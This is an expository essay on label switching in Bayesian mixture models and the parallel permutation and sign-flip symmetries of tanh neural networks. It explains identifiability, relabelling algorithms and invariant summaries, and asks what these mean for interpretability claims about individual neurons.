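# Label switching in mixture models and what it implies for claims about individual hidden units in neural networks

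## Mixtures, hidden units and identifiability

Label switching is a problem in the statistical analysis of mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups, or components. Whoever fits the model numbers the components, but the data don't determine the numbering. Swapping components 1 and 2, along with their parameters, leaves the fit exactly as good as before, so a statement like "component 1 has mean 4" may carry no information about the data. Similarly, the hidden units of an artificial neural network, which compute intermediate values between input and output, can trade places without changing the output for any input, and in some networks they can also change sign. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, nonetheless make many claims about individual units.

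The comparison raises the questions of whether the statisticians' warning about "component 1" also applies to "hidden unit 1", and which claims about single units are still either true or false when all equivalent networks are treated as the same network. Bayesian statisticians, mathematicians who study neural networks and interpretability researchers have each worked on parts of these questions, mostly without addressing one another.

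### A mixture of two normal distributions

The density of a finite mixture is

p(y) = Σₖ wₖ g(y | θₖ), with k running from 1 to K.

Here y is an observation, K is the number of components, and g is a family of probability densities that the analyst chooses beforehand, often the normal family. The parameters of component k, such as its mean and variance, are θₖ. The weight wₖ is the component's share of the mixture, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Drawing an observation from the mixture is equivalent to picking a component at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then drawing a value from that component's density.

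Green (2017) retells a famous early example in *Introduction to finite mixtures*. In 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that a histogram of body proportions in female shore crabs was lopsided, and speculated that the population was splitting in two. Karl Pearson then fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the measurements. In applications like this, the components represent real subgroups. In others, Green notes, they are only a convenient way to model an irregularly shaped density, and nobody expects a component to correspond to anything real.

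For example, suppose a mixture has two normal components with variance 1, means 0 and 4, and weights 0.3 and 0.7. With the parameters written as weights and means (w₁, μ₁; w₂, μ₂), this mixture is (0.3, 0; 0.7, 4), and swapping the labels gives (0.7, 4; 0.3, 0). These are different points in parameter space, but they give the same density at every y because the swap only reorders the two terms of the sum. The density is about 0.120 at y = 0 and 0.279 at y = 4 under either labelling.

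The likelihood of a parameter vector is the probability density it assigns to the observed data. For independent observations, this is the product of the separate densities, so if the data were just the two values 0 and 4, both labellings would have likelihood 0.120 × 0.279, or about 0.033. A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a probability distribution over parameter vectors that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, which expresses belief after seeing the data. If swapping the labels leaves the prior unchanged, it also leaves the posterior unchanged, as a case study from the statistical software project Stan proves in a few lines. Collecting more data does not remove this symmetry. Algorithms that sample from the posterior may therefore renumber the components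 as they run, hence the name "label switching".

### A network with two hidden units

The simplest network with the same freedom has one number as input, one number as output and a single layer of hidden units:

f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ), with i running from 1 to n.

Hidden unit i multiplies the input x by its incoming weight bᵢ, adds its bias cᵢ, and applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The result is the unit's activation. The network multiplies each activation by an outgoing weight aᵢ, sums the n products, and adds an output bias d. With several inputs and outputs, bᵢ and aᵢ become lists of numbers, but the structure stays the same.

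As in the mixture, the order of the terms does not matter, so swapping two units along with their weights and biases leaves the output unchanged. Flipping the signs of aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together also has no effect, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and so (−aᵢ) tanh(−bᵢx − cᵢ) = aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ). A renumbering of the units combined with any choice of sign flips is called a signed permutation.

The network f(x) = 2 tanh(3x + 1) − tanh(x − 2) has d = 0 and two hidden units, each written as (b, c, a). Swapping the two units leaves f unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of all three parameters in either unit, so eight parameter vectors give the same function.

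| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | The sum, written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, −2, −1) | 2 tanh(3x + 1) − tanh(x − 2) |
| 2 | (−3, −1, −2) | (1, −2, −1) | −2 tanh(−3x − 1) − tanh(x − 2) |
| 3 | (3, 1, 2) | (−1, 2, 1) | 2 tanh(3x + 1) + tanh(−x + 2) |
| 4 | (−3, −1, −2) | (−1, 2, 1) | −2 tanh(−3x − 1) + tanh(−x + 2) |
| 5 | (1, −2, −1) | (3, 1, 2) | −tanh(x − 2) + 2 tanh(3x + 1) |
| 6 | (1, −2, −1) | (−3, −1, −2) | −tanh(x − 2) − 2 tanh(−3x − 1) |
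| 7 | (−1, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | tanh(−x + 2) + 2 tanh(3x + 1) |
| 8 | (−1, 2, 1) | (−3, −1, −2) | tanh(−x + 2) − 2 tanh(−3x − 1) |

At x = 0, for instance, every row gives about 2.487. No ninth parameter vector computes the same function in a network of this size. This follows from a theorem that goes back to work by Héctor Sussmann in 1992. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem and prove it again in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*. A network is irreducible if no network with fewer hidden units could compute its function. According to the theorem, two irreducible one-layer tanh networks compute the same function only if a signed permutation turns one into the other. Such a network is irreducible if every unit has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights and no two units share the same incoming weights and bias, up to sign. The example meets these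 conditions, since (3, 1) is neither (1, −2) nor its negative. The conditions are easy to meet. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, point out that, for tanh networks of any depth, the parameter vectors that violate conditions of this kind fill no volume in parameter space.

### The vocabulary of identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if the distribution or function that the model produces determines it uniquely. By this definition, μ₁ in the mixture is not identifiable. Neither is b₁ in the network, because the network can produce the same function with b₁ = 3, −3, 1 or −1.

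Statisticians disagree about whether relabelling alone makes a mixture non-identifiable. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) treats a mixture as never identifiable, because one can always permute the indices. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) defines a family of mixtures as identifiable if equal densities imply equal components and weights after some renumbering. Green goes further and argues that the numbering is an artefact of notation. In this view, the proper object of inference is the mixing distribution, which in the example puts weight 0.3 on the mean 0 and weight 0.7 on the mean 4, and has no "first" component. The dispute seems to be about terminology, because all three would agree on what one can infer from the data. "Identifiable up to relabelling" is a safe way to put it. Green cites a 1963 result by Henry Teicher showing that finite normal mixtures have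 this property.

The orbit of a parameter vector is the set of all vectors that signed permutations can produce from it, here the eight rows of the table. Its equivalence class is the set of all parameter vectors of the same architecture that compute the same function. The two sets coincide for this network, but they can differ. A third hidden unit with outgoing weight 0 could have any incoming weight and bias without affecting the function, so adding one would make the equivalence class infinite, while each orbit would remain finite. The quotient is the space formed by treating all members of an orbit, or of an equivalence class, as a single point. Green's mixing distribution is in effect a point in such a quotient. For the network, the corresponding point is an unnumbered pair of units, each defined up to sign.

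One can also define a canonical form by using a fixed rule to pick one representative from each orbit. For example, requiring positive incoming weights in increasing order selects row 5. Mixture analysts do something similar when they require, say, μ₁ < μ₂.

A claim is invariant if its truth value is the same for every member of the orbit or equivalence class. "Unit 1 has a positive activation exactly when x is greater than −1/3" holds in two of the table's eight rows. "The activation of unit 1 changes sign at x = −1/3" holds in four, because flipping the unit's sign doesn't affect its truth but swapping the units does. "Some unit's activation changes sign at x = −1/3" holds in all eight, so it is invariant. It still concerns a single hidden unit, but identifies that unit by a property instead of a number. Green likewise notes that one cannot unambiguously estimate the parameters of component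 1 in a mixture, but can estimate the weight of the component with the largest variance.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) bring a closely related idea into interpretability in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They call a quantity identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is constant within each class and varies between classes. Invariance satisfies only the first condition. For example, "the network has two hidden units" is constant across the eight rows, but it doesn't distinguish f from other functions that two-unit networks compute.

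### What researchers claim about units

Work on language models usually calls a hidden unit a "neuron". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a neuron as one coordinate of the intermediate layer inside a feed-forward block. A neuron "fires" when its activation is positive. There are two main kinds of claims about neurons, which Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

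"Unit 7 detects X" is a claim about when the unit is active. Huang and colleagues read it strictly, to mean that the unit activates on all inputs that refer to X and on no others. Testing such a claim requires a set of inputs and a rule for summarising the activations. Wilam (2026) stresses in *Calibrated concept profiles* that the researcher chooses the inputs, so the result describes the unit's response to that chosen population. "Removing unit 7 causes Y" is a claim about what the rest of the network does with the unit. Researchers test it by ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation with zero or another value and observing the output. Evidence of detection does not establish causation, since a network may encode information that it never uses.

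Huang and colleagues applied both tests to descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, using a sample of 300 neurons from those with the best-scoring descriptions. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the test strings that fitted its description, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the description. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role that the descriptions suggested. These failures are unrelated to renumbering, because each claim was either true or false of GPT-2 XL, and many were false.

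A recent causal study is more favourable to claims about groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an", including neuron 5664 in layer 2 (L2:5664). Removing all six changed the model's next-word probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means no change and larger values mean a greater change. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged, but so did removing any one of the six identified neurons. The claim that removing the six together disrupts the prediction is therefore well supported, while the same claim about L2:5664 alone is close to false.

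These language models do not use tanh, but their neurons can still be renumbered without changing the model's output. Whether flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged depends on the activation function.

### One network, one function or many training runs

A sentence such as "unit 7 detects X" can be about different things, and the warning from mixture models applies differently to each.

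A claim about a hidden unit may be about one stored network. Llama-3.1-8B is a particular file of numbers, and L2:5664 is the address of a neuron in that file. The same neuron has a different address in other, equivalent files, but that doesn't change what happens when someone removes it from this one, and anyone with the file can repeat that test.

The claim may instead be about the function that the network computes, and then it must hold for every network in the equivalence class. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues impose a similar requirement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) on attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Their axiom requires a method to give identical attributions for any two networks that produce identical outputs on every input, even if their internals differ. Claims about hidden units can meet the same standard if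 they are invariant across the class. By the theorem above, for instance, any two-unit tanh network that computes the example function must contain a unit whose activation changes sign at −1/3.

In the notebook entry *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi deliberately moves from the stored network to the function it computes. Shalizi allows that unit 37 of some network may represent a grandmother's face, but argues that there may be completely equivalent networks in which no single unit does, in which case finding one that did was luck. Swaps and sign flips cannot produce such networks, since they only move the unit or reverse its sign. Shalizi has in mind something like a rotation, which would blend several units together, and calls part of the argument a hunch. Bioli and colleagues' theorem rules out such blends for irreducible one-layer tanh networks of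 a fixed size.

Finally, the sentence may be about the population of networks that training could produce from different random starting points. A unit's number is nearly useless here, because the usual random starting weights favour no unit over another and training preserves that symmetry, so chance decides which unit takes on which role. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, use "neuron identifiability" for the special case in which the same features land on the same neurons in run after run, and study changes to the architecture that encourage it. Their term describes the outcome of training, whereas identifiability in the statistical sense relates parameters to a function. Even if we ignore the numbers, two runs may end in good solutions that no relabelling or sign flip turns into one another. This is genuine multimodality, and we can only find out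 how common it is by comparing trained networks.

Such comparisons are scarce. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, argues that most work on circuits (groups of components that jointly carry out a task) examines a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically do not know whether it would also appear if the model were trained with a different random seed. A survey of existing models would not be enough either. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that developers build models to serve particular research or commercial interests, so the available models are not a representative sample of the possible ones.

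## Label switching in mixture models

Renumbering the components of a mixture does not change the density of the data, so it matters only when the analyst asks about individual components, such as where a component's mean lies or which observations belong to it. In a standard Bayesian analysis, the answers to these questions are the same for every component, whatever the data.

### Why all components have the same posterior

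There are K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 ways to number K components, or 2 for two components, 24 for four and 720 for six. A prior is exchangeable if renumbering the components leaves it unchanged. In *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models*, Grün and Malsiner-Walli (2022) consider such a prior sensible when the analyst has no clear information to distinguish the components in advance. With an exchangeable prior, renumbering also leaves the posterior unchanged, so if the posterior has a peak, or mode, at one numbering, it has an equally high mode at each of the others. This gives K! modes as long as the components differ from one another.

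The marginal posterior of a component is the posterior distribution of its own parameters, ignoring all the others. Every parameter vector with, for example, μ₁ > 3 has a partner of equal posterior density in which components 1 and 2 have swapped parameters, so that μ₂ > 3. Summing over all such pairs shows that the probability that μ₁ > 3 equals the probability that μ₂ > 3. The same argument works for any statement about a component's parameters and for any two components, so all K marginal posteriors are identical.

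The probability that a given observation came from component k is also the same for every k. These K probabilities add to 1, so each is 1/K. Stephens (1997), in *Bayesian Methods for Mixtures of Normal Distributions*, points out that this makes them useless for sorting observations into groups. Newman (2025), in *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models*, concludes that one cannot meaningfully ask which component an observation belongs to.

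The mixture with means 0 and 4 shows what happens to averages. Suppose there is so much data that the posterior lies almost entirely near the two labellings (0.3, 0; 0.7, 4) and (0.7, 4; 0.3, 0), with probability one half near each. The posterior means are then

E(μ₁) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 and E(μ₂) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

E(w₁) = ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5 and E(w₂) = ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5.

Putting these four numbers back into the mixture formula gives two identical components, which together form a single normal distribution with mean 2. Its density is 0.399 at y = 2, where the correct value is 0.054, and 0.054 at y = 4, where the correct value is 0.279. The overall mean is also wrong, at 2 instead of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.

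Averaging the density itself avoids this problem, because both labellings give the same density at every y. The Stan user's guide concludes more generally that only inferences unaffected by label switching are sound in such models. Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, calls the answers from averaging component parameters "nonsensical". Asymmetric priors do not help much, since Celeux, Hurn and Robert (2000), in *Computational and Inferential Difficulties with Mixture Posterior Distributions*, find posterior means unusable under most of them as well.

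### What a sampler shows

The posterior of a mixture is too complicated to work out by hand, so analysts explore it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC algorithm produces a long sequence of parameter vectors, called draws, each depending on the one before. In the long run, the fraction of draws in each region of parameter space matches that region's posterior probability. The most popular MCMC algorithm for mixtures is the Gibbs sampler. It randomly assigns each observation to a component, with probabilities that depend on the current parameters, then draws new parameters given those assignments, and repeats.

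Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, demonstrate the consequences of label switching on several data sets. (This is D. A. Stephens, not Matthew Stephens, who wrote the 1997 thesis and the 2000 paper.) One data set, Weldon's crabs, contains 1,000 measurements of the ratio of forehead to body length. They fitted two normal components and kept 88,000 draws, renumbering the components to bring out the symmetry. The estimated posteriors of the two means were the same, each with two peaks, and the probability of belonging to component 1 was close to one half for every crab. The two peaks correspond to the two possible populations, but neither the posterior average of a component's mean nor the membership probabilities show this.

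They also simulated 100 points from four equally weighted normal distributions with means −3, 0, 3 and 6 and standard deviation 0.55, and ran a Gibbs sampler for 150,000 iterations after a discarded initial period. The sampler settled on four stable, well-separated means that matched the data, even though it had visited only one of the posterior's 24 equally good modes. They then tried tempering, which temporarily flattens the posterior so that the sampler can cross the low-probability regions between modes, and this sampler reached 22 of the 24.

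Researchers disagree about whether the first sampler failed. Jasra and colleagues regard visiting all the labellings as a minimum requirement for convergence, because the analyst knows beforehand that the modes exist. Yet they also quote Celeux and colleagues as conceding that visiting all K! modes is statistically redundant. The other 23 modes are exact copies, which an analyst can produce by renumbering the draws at random. Stephens, in the thesis, considers it enough to explore one set of modes properly. Geweke (2007), in *Interpretation and inference in mixture models*, likewise maintains that simple and widely used algorithms reliably recover the whole posterior.

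Missing the relabelled copies of a mode does no harm in itself, but it is a sign that the sampler has trouble crossing regions of low posterior probability and may also be missing modes that are not copies. This happened with the crab data. A sampler with the number of components fixed at two never reached a substantively different mode, so Jasra and colleagues used one that could also change the number of components. That case makes it hard to accept Geweke's reassurance as a general rule.

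### Ordering constraints and the galaxy data

The oldest remedy is to order the components by one type of parameter, usually the mean, renumbering them in every draw so that μ₁ < μ₂ < … < μ_K. Averages over the renumbered draws then differ between components. This works in the example with means 0 and 4, where component 1 gets mean 0 and weight 0.3 in every draw.

An ordering constraint changes the prior. The new prior is K! times the old one where the means are in increasing order, and zero elsewhere. Stephens proved that renumbering the draws after sampling gives the same results as imposing the constraint from the start, so the constraint need not interfere with the sampler, though it can still affect the conclusions.

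The standard example uses the velocities at which 82 distant galaxies are moving away from ours. Clusters in the velocities would suggest clusters of galaxies in space. Jasra and colleagues fitted six normal components, ran a Gibbs sampler for 20,000 iterations and put the six means in order. The posteriors of the second and fifth means still had several peaks. They compared the ordered averages with averages from the relabelling algorithm described below. They believe this algorithm isolates one of the 720 symmetric modes.

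| Component | Mean with ordering | Mean with relabelling algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.07 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 16.46 | 19.01 |
| 3 | 19.90 | 19.88 |
| 4 | 22.21 | 22.71 |
| 5 | 25.62 | 22.86 |
| 6 | 34.84 | 32.92 |

Both columns add up to about 127.1 because they come from the same draws, and renumbering the components of a draw doesn't change the sum of their means. The sum is invariant and determined by the data, but how it divides among "component 1" to "component 6" depends on the numbering rule.

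Stephens's thesis, which fits the same kind of model to the same data, suggests why ordering fails here. One of the six components has a weight of only 0.03 and a variance of about 90, whereas the tight cluster near 10 has a variance of about 0.6. Few observations determine the broad component's mean, so it varies widely between draws. Suppose it is 5 in one draw and 40 in the next. In the first draw, ordering labels the broad component 1 and the cluster near 10 as 2. In the second, the cluster near 10 becomes component 1, and the other clusters' labels also drop by one. A single poorly determined component can therefore change the labels of all the others, so the ordered averages mix different clusters together.

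Ordering by variance or weight may work better in a particular case, but it can fail in the same way. When each observation has several measurements, there may be no natural order, and Jasra and colleagues consider it almost impossible to find a suitable constraint. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, a guide to a software package of relabelling methods, says that a constraint rarely separates the symmetric modes.

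*Folded Transport MCMC* (Hu, 2026) recently revived the idea in a different role, by restricting the sampler itself to a fundamental domain, a region that contains exactly one parameter vector from each set of equivalent ones. For a mixture, this can be the region where the components are in increasing order of their means. The method multiplies the posterior density there by K! so that the total probability is again 1. It proposes new parameter vectors using a normalising flow, a trainable function that turns simple random numbers into approximate draws from a complicated distribution. An acceptance step corrects for the flow's errors.

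Hu objects that renumbering the components after sampling tidies up the output without showing that the sampler has converged. On a three-component test case, renumbering gave correct estimates but no assurance of convergence. Hu's method gives a numerical lower bound on the speed of convergence, valid for the high-probability core of the posterior. Restricting the domain improved this bound by factors of 2 to 145 across the experiments. This is progress on exploring the posterior, but it does little for interpretation, since sorting by the mean gives "component 2" the same meaning as under an ordinary ordering constraint. In the galaxy data, that label would still jump between clusters.

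### Stephens's relabelling algorithm

One can also choose the numbering of components that makes the draws agree as closely as possible, instead of fixing a rule in advance. The best-known algorithm for this comes from Stephens's thesis. It compares draws by their classification probabilities pᵢₖ, where pᵢₖ is the probability that observation i came from component k, given the parameters in that draw. These probabilities are informative within a single draw and become 1/K only after averaging over all the labellings.

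1. Start with some numbering of the components in each draw, such as the one the sampler produced.
2. Average the classification probabilities over all draws. Call the averages qᵢₖ.
3. In each draw, choose the numbering that brings its probabilities closest to the averages, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ log(pᵢₖ / qᵢₖ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total divergence stops falling.

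For example, there might be two observations, 0 and 4, and three draws that all have the parameters of the earlier example. Component 1 has mean 0 in draws 1 and 2, but component 2 has mean 0 in draw 3. Each observation belongs to the component centred on it with a probability above 0.999, which we can round to 1. For the observation at 0, the average probabilities are then 2/3 for component 1 and 1/3 for component 2, and for the observation at 4 they are the reverse. Draw 3 has a divergence from these averages of 2 log 3, or about 2.20. Swapping its labels reduces the divergence to 2 log 1.5, or about 0.81, so the algorithm swaps them. Every average is now 1 or 0, all three draws match the averages, and the algorithm stops.

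With only two draws, labelled in opposite ways, every average would be one half and neither swap would improve anything, so the algorithm would be stuck at the start. The algorithm always stops, but not necessarily at the best solution, so Stephens suggests running it from several starting points. On the galaxy data, ten starting points led to several different solutions with very similar implications. A related algorithm, which compares the shapes of the components instead of the classification probabilities, gave the same solution all ten times. The two algorithms put all but one of the galaxies into the same groups, and both assigned no galaxies to the sixth component.

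When applied to the crab data, the algorithm produced μ₁ < μ₂ in every draw, although it had not been set up to order the means, and the membership probabilities moved well away from one half. Jasra and colleagues take this as an example of how relabelling in general imposes a constraint, as ordering does, but derives it from the draws. They think researchers underappreciate that this changes the statistical model. The algorithm also stores a probability for every combination of draw, observation and component, which, as Papastamoulis notes, can take a lot of memory. Faster alternatives match each draw to one reference draw, but the reference may come from a dominant mode and lead the analyst to overlook smaller modes.

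Successful relabelling doesn't guarantee that the components are real groups. Jasra and colleagues analysed the heights of 454 plants known to be of two types, although the histogram shows little sign of two groups. Without relabelling, both component means averaged 13.82 and the weight of the first component was 0.52. With relabelling, the means were 13.75 and 13.90 and the weight was 0.80, compared with 0.566 in the original analysis of the plants. They think that the algorithm worked, and that the relabelled output correctly shows that a single component would explain these data well enough. Someone who assumed that the two relabelled components were the two types of plant would probably get their proportions wrong.

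### Summaries that need no labels

A third approach is to ask only questions whose answers do not depend on the labels. The analyst chooses a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each possible answer given the true parameters. Renumbering the components must not change the penalty. The analyst then averages the penalty over the draws and searches for the answer with the lowest average.

Grouping observations is a typical use. One loss function that Jasra and colleagues describe adds one point for every pair of observations that the answer groups together although they come from different components, and one point for every pair that it wrongly separates. The expected loss depends only on how often each pair shares a component, so the calculation uses no labels. Suppose that observations A and B share a component in 80% of the draws, B and C in 40%, and A and C in 30%. Grouping A with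 B and leaving C apart has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9. Putting all three together has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.5, and so does keeping all three apart. The other two groupings have higher expected losses, so the best answer is {A, B} and {C}.

Jasra and colleagues find this approach more satisfactory than constraints from a Bayesian point of view, because it doesn't change the prior. Its drawbacks are that every new question needs its own loss function, the search for the best answer can be slow, and some questions can't be framed this way. In their own work, they use it when they want a single result, such as a grouping, and relabel when they want many facts about the components. They use simple ordering only when it is obvious how to undo the switching.

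Newman takes a similar approach, using a sampler that draws groupings of the observations directly, with the component parameters integrated out, and lets the labels switch freely. He argues that forbidding the switches works well when the posterior is concentrated around one grouping but gives biased estimates when it is broad. An analyst who wants a single grouping can afterwards construct a consensus clustering, the grouping that best captures what the draws have in common. This is again based on the share of draws in which two observations belong together.

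Newman applied the method to a 2011 opinion poll of 1,566 Americans by CBS and the *New York Times*. When he arranged the results in a table, with similar respondents next to each other, eight blocks stood out, although one had only five members. The posterior probability that there were exactly eight classes was 0.74. One can discuss who is in which block without deciding which block is "class 1".

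The simplest way to avoid label switching is to report only the parameter vector with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate. Its numbering of the components is arbitrary, but a single estimate has only one numbering, so no labels can switch. However, reporting only this estimate discards the uncertainty. Jasra and colleagues reject it as a general solution because it can't represent competing explanations of the data, which in their experience are quite common.

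### Genuine multimodality

Genuine multimodality in a mixture means that there are competing explanations of the data. Stephens found a clear case when he fitted three t-distributions, which resemble normal distributions but allow more extreme values, to the galaxy velocities. In most of the 10,000 draws he kept, the three means were near 10, 20 and 23, and the labels of the last two occasionally switched. But in one stretch of 326 consecutive draws, the means were near 10, 21 and 34. The first solution uses two components for the galaxies in the middle of the range, while the second uses one for those galaxies and another for the few fastest ones.

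No permutation of the means 10, 20 and 23 gives 10, 21 and 34, so relabelling cannot reconcile the two solutions. One of Stephens's two algorithms assigned all the means near 34 to the same component, and the other split them between two. Stephens thought it made no sense to average over such different descriptions of the data, so he separated the draws by eye and analysed each set on its own. The smaller set contained 3.26% of the draws, but this is a poor estimate of that mode's probability because the sampler had entered it only once.

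The boundary between the two kinds of multimodality is not always clear. In the six-component fit, the estimated densities of two relabelled components were bumpy, which Stephens attributed to milder genuine multimodality. He asked how different modes must be before they should be treated separately, and admitted he had no answer beyond intuition. The newer methods don't remove the problem. Hu notes that modes unrelated by symmetry may remain in the restricted domain, and Newman warns that several very different groupings can all have high posterior probability, in which case no single consensus represents them well.

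### Interpreting components or the whole mixture

Statisticians agree that permuting the component labels leaves the likelihood unchanged, and that averages of each component's parameters over the raw posterior samples are useless. They disagree about whether to relabel the samples and then interpret individual components, or to interpret only the whole mixture and the probabilities that observations belong to the same component.

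Stephens offers two defences of relabelling. In the "revisionist" defence, the analyst shows several possible labellings to an expert, who recognises one of them as physically meaningful. Relabelling then refines the prior after the analyst has seen the data, which many Bayesians dislike because a prior is supposed to express what one believed beforehand. The "mode-hunter" defence treats relabelling as a way to summarise one of the K! identical parts of the posterior, without claiming that the labels stand for anything. Its drawback, according to Stephens, is that only a revisionist can ask how likely it is that a given galaxy came from the component near 10. Jasra and colleagues find the revisionist defence credible because someone who wants to learn from the parameters of a mixture must be able to interpret them.

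The case for analysing the mixture as a whole is that predictions, densities and rates of shared membership follow from the model and the data alone. Geweke argues that whether the symmetry matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. It causes no problems of interpretation for prediction, which doesn't depend on the labels, but classification does and therefore requires valid inequality constraints and possibly a very large sample.

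The two camps may disagree less than they appear to, because a good label is often short for a description. Newman also studied a candy dispenser that colleagues suspected was unfair. From 853 pushes of the button, he inferred a miserly component, which gives about 7.4 candies on average and accounts for 55% of the pushes, and a generous one, which gives about 16. Statements about "the generous component" are invariant to relabeling, as are Green's statements about the component with the largest variance. Stephens's galaxy question is also invariant if "the component near 10" means the one whose mean is closest to 10.

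By this standard, the ordered means in the galaxy data are also invariant. Renumbering the components does not change the posterior distribution of "the second-smallest of the six means", which has an average of 16.46. But that description refers to one cluster in some draws and a different cluster in others, so a statement about a component can be invariant without being about any one group in the data.

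## The view that the warning carries over to tanh networks

A tanh layer has the same permutation symmetry as a mixture, and its hidden units can also change sign. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) and *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) both compare the symmetries of network weights to label switching in mixtures. Both papers are about sampling the weights, and neither discusses what single units detect. But if the comparison holds, "hidden unit 1 detects X" has the same problem as "component 1 has mean 4", or a worse one.

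### Counting the equivalent networks

A layer with H hidden units has H! numberings and 2^H combinations of sign flips, so it has 2^H × H! signed permutations. Two units have 4 × 2 = 8, the number of rows in the earlier table, and ten units have about 3.7 billion. Wiese and colleagues give the figure for 128 units as about 1.31 × 10^254. A mixture with 128 components has 128! labellings, or about 3.9 × 10^215, so the sign flips multiply the count by about 3.4 × 10^38.

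With several hidden layers, the counts for each layer multiply together. Renumbering the first layer's units means reordering the second layer's incoming weights to match, and flipping the sign of a first-layer unit means reversing the signs of its weights into the second layer. The second layer then receives the same sums as before, so its signed permutation can be chosen independently. Wiese and colleagues' larger test network has three layers of 16 units, and therefore (2^16 × 16!)³, or about 2.58 × 10^54, equivalent versions of a typical parameter vector.

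Robert Hecht-Nielsen studied this structure in 1990. According to a summary by Papamarkou and colleagues, he found that the invertible linear maps that preserve the output form a group, so combining or undoing them always gives another such map. He also found that a cone-shaped region of parameter space contains an equivalent of every parameter vector. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) worked out the tanh case in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*. They identified the group as a product of Weyl groups, which are known from the study of reflections, and derived simple equations for wedge-shaped and cone-shaped regions to which the search for a good network could be limited. These regions fill only a minute fraction of the space. For a layer with one input, one such wedge is 0 < b₁ < b₂ < … < b_H, the same rule that picked out row 5 of the table.

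Chen and colleagues also showed that all the copies of an optimal parameter vector lie on one sphere. Signed permutations only reorder numbers and change their signs, so the sum of squares stays the same. In the two-unit example, it is 9 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 20 in every row. The eight rows also average to the zero vector, which is the centre of the sphere. The incoming weight of unit 1, for instance, takes the values 3, −3, 3, −3, 1, 1, −1 and −1.

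### Identical units with weights that average to zero

A Bayesian neural network has a prior and a posterior over its weights, as a Bayesian mixture does over its component parameters. The usual prior makes all the weights independent and normal, with mean 0 and the same variance. Its density depends only on the sum of the squared weights, so signed permutations do not affect it. They don't affect the likelihood either, which depends on the weights only through the function the network computes. All equivalent parameter vectors therefore have the same posterior density, as Wiese and colleagues prove.

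The argument about mixture components also applies to the units of a layer, so all units in a layer have the same marginal posterior. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) reaches the same conclusion from permutations alone, so it is not limited to tanh.

Sign flips have a further consequence that mixtures lack. Flipping unit 1 pairs every parameter vector in which b₁ = t with an equally probable one in which b₁ = −t. The posterior of b₁ is therefore symmetric around zero, and its mean must satisfy

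E(b₁) = E(−b₁) = −E(b₁), so E(b₁) = 0.

The same holds for the bias c₁ and the outgoing weight a₁, whatever the data. In a deeper network, every weight has a hidden unit at one end or both, and flipping one such unit reverses the weight's sign. Only the output-layer biases can have a nonzero posterior mean.

The posterior distribution of the unit's activation is also symmetric around zero, because each flip turns a positive activation into a negative one. At any input x, the posterior probability that tanh(b₁x + c₁) is positive is therefore exactly one half. If "unit 1 detects X" means that its activation is positive on X, the posterior supports the claim equally for every input. This corresponds to the useless 1/K membership probabilities in a mixture.

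Averaging gives a worse result for the network than for the mixture. In the mixture with means 0 and 4, the averaged components formed a single normal distribution with mean 2, which was wrong but still roughly where the data were. Averaging the weights of the two-unit network over its eight equivalent versions sets both units' weights to zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input, whereas the correct output at x = 0 is 2.487.

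Some quantities, such as the product ab of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, stay the same when both weights change sign. In the example, this product is 3 × 2 = 6 for one unit and 1 × (−1) = −1 for the other. But the units can still be swapped, so E(a₁b₁) and E(a₂b₂) are both ½ × 6 + ½ × (−1) = 2.5, which describes neither unit. Removing the sign ambiguity therefore leaves the network with the same label-switching problem as the mixture.

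### Removing the symmetries from a three-unit network

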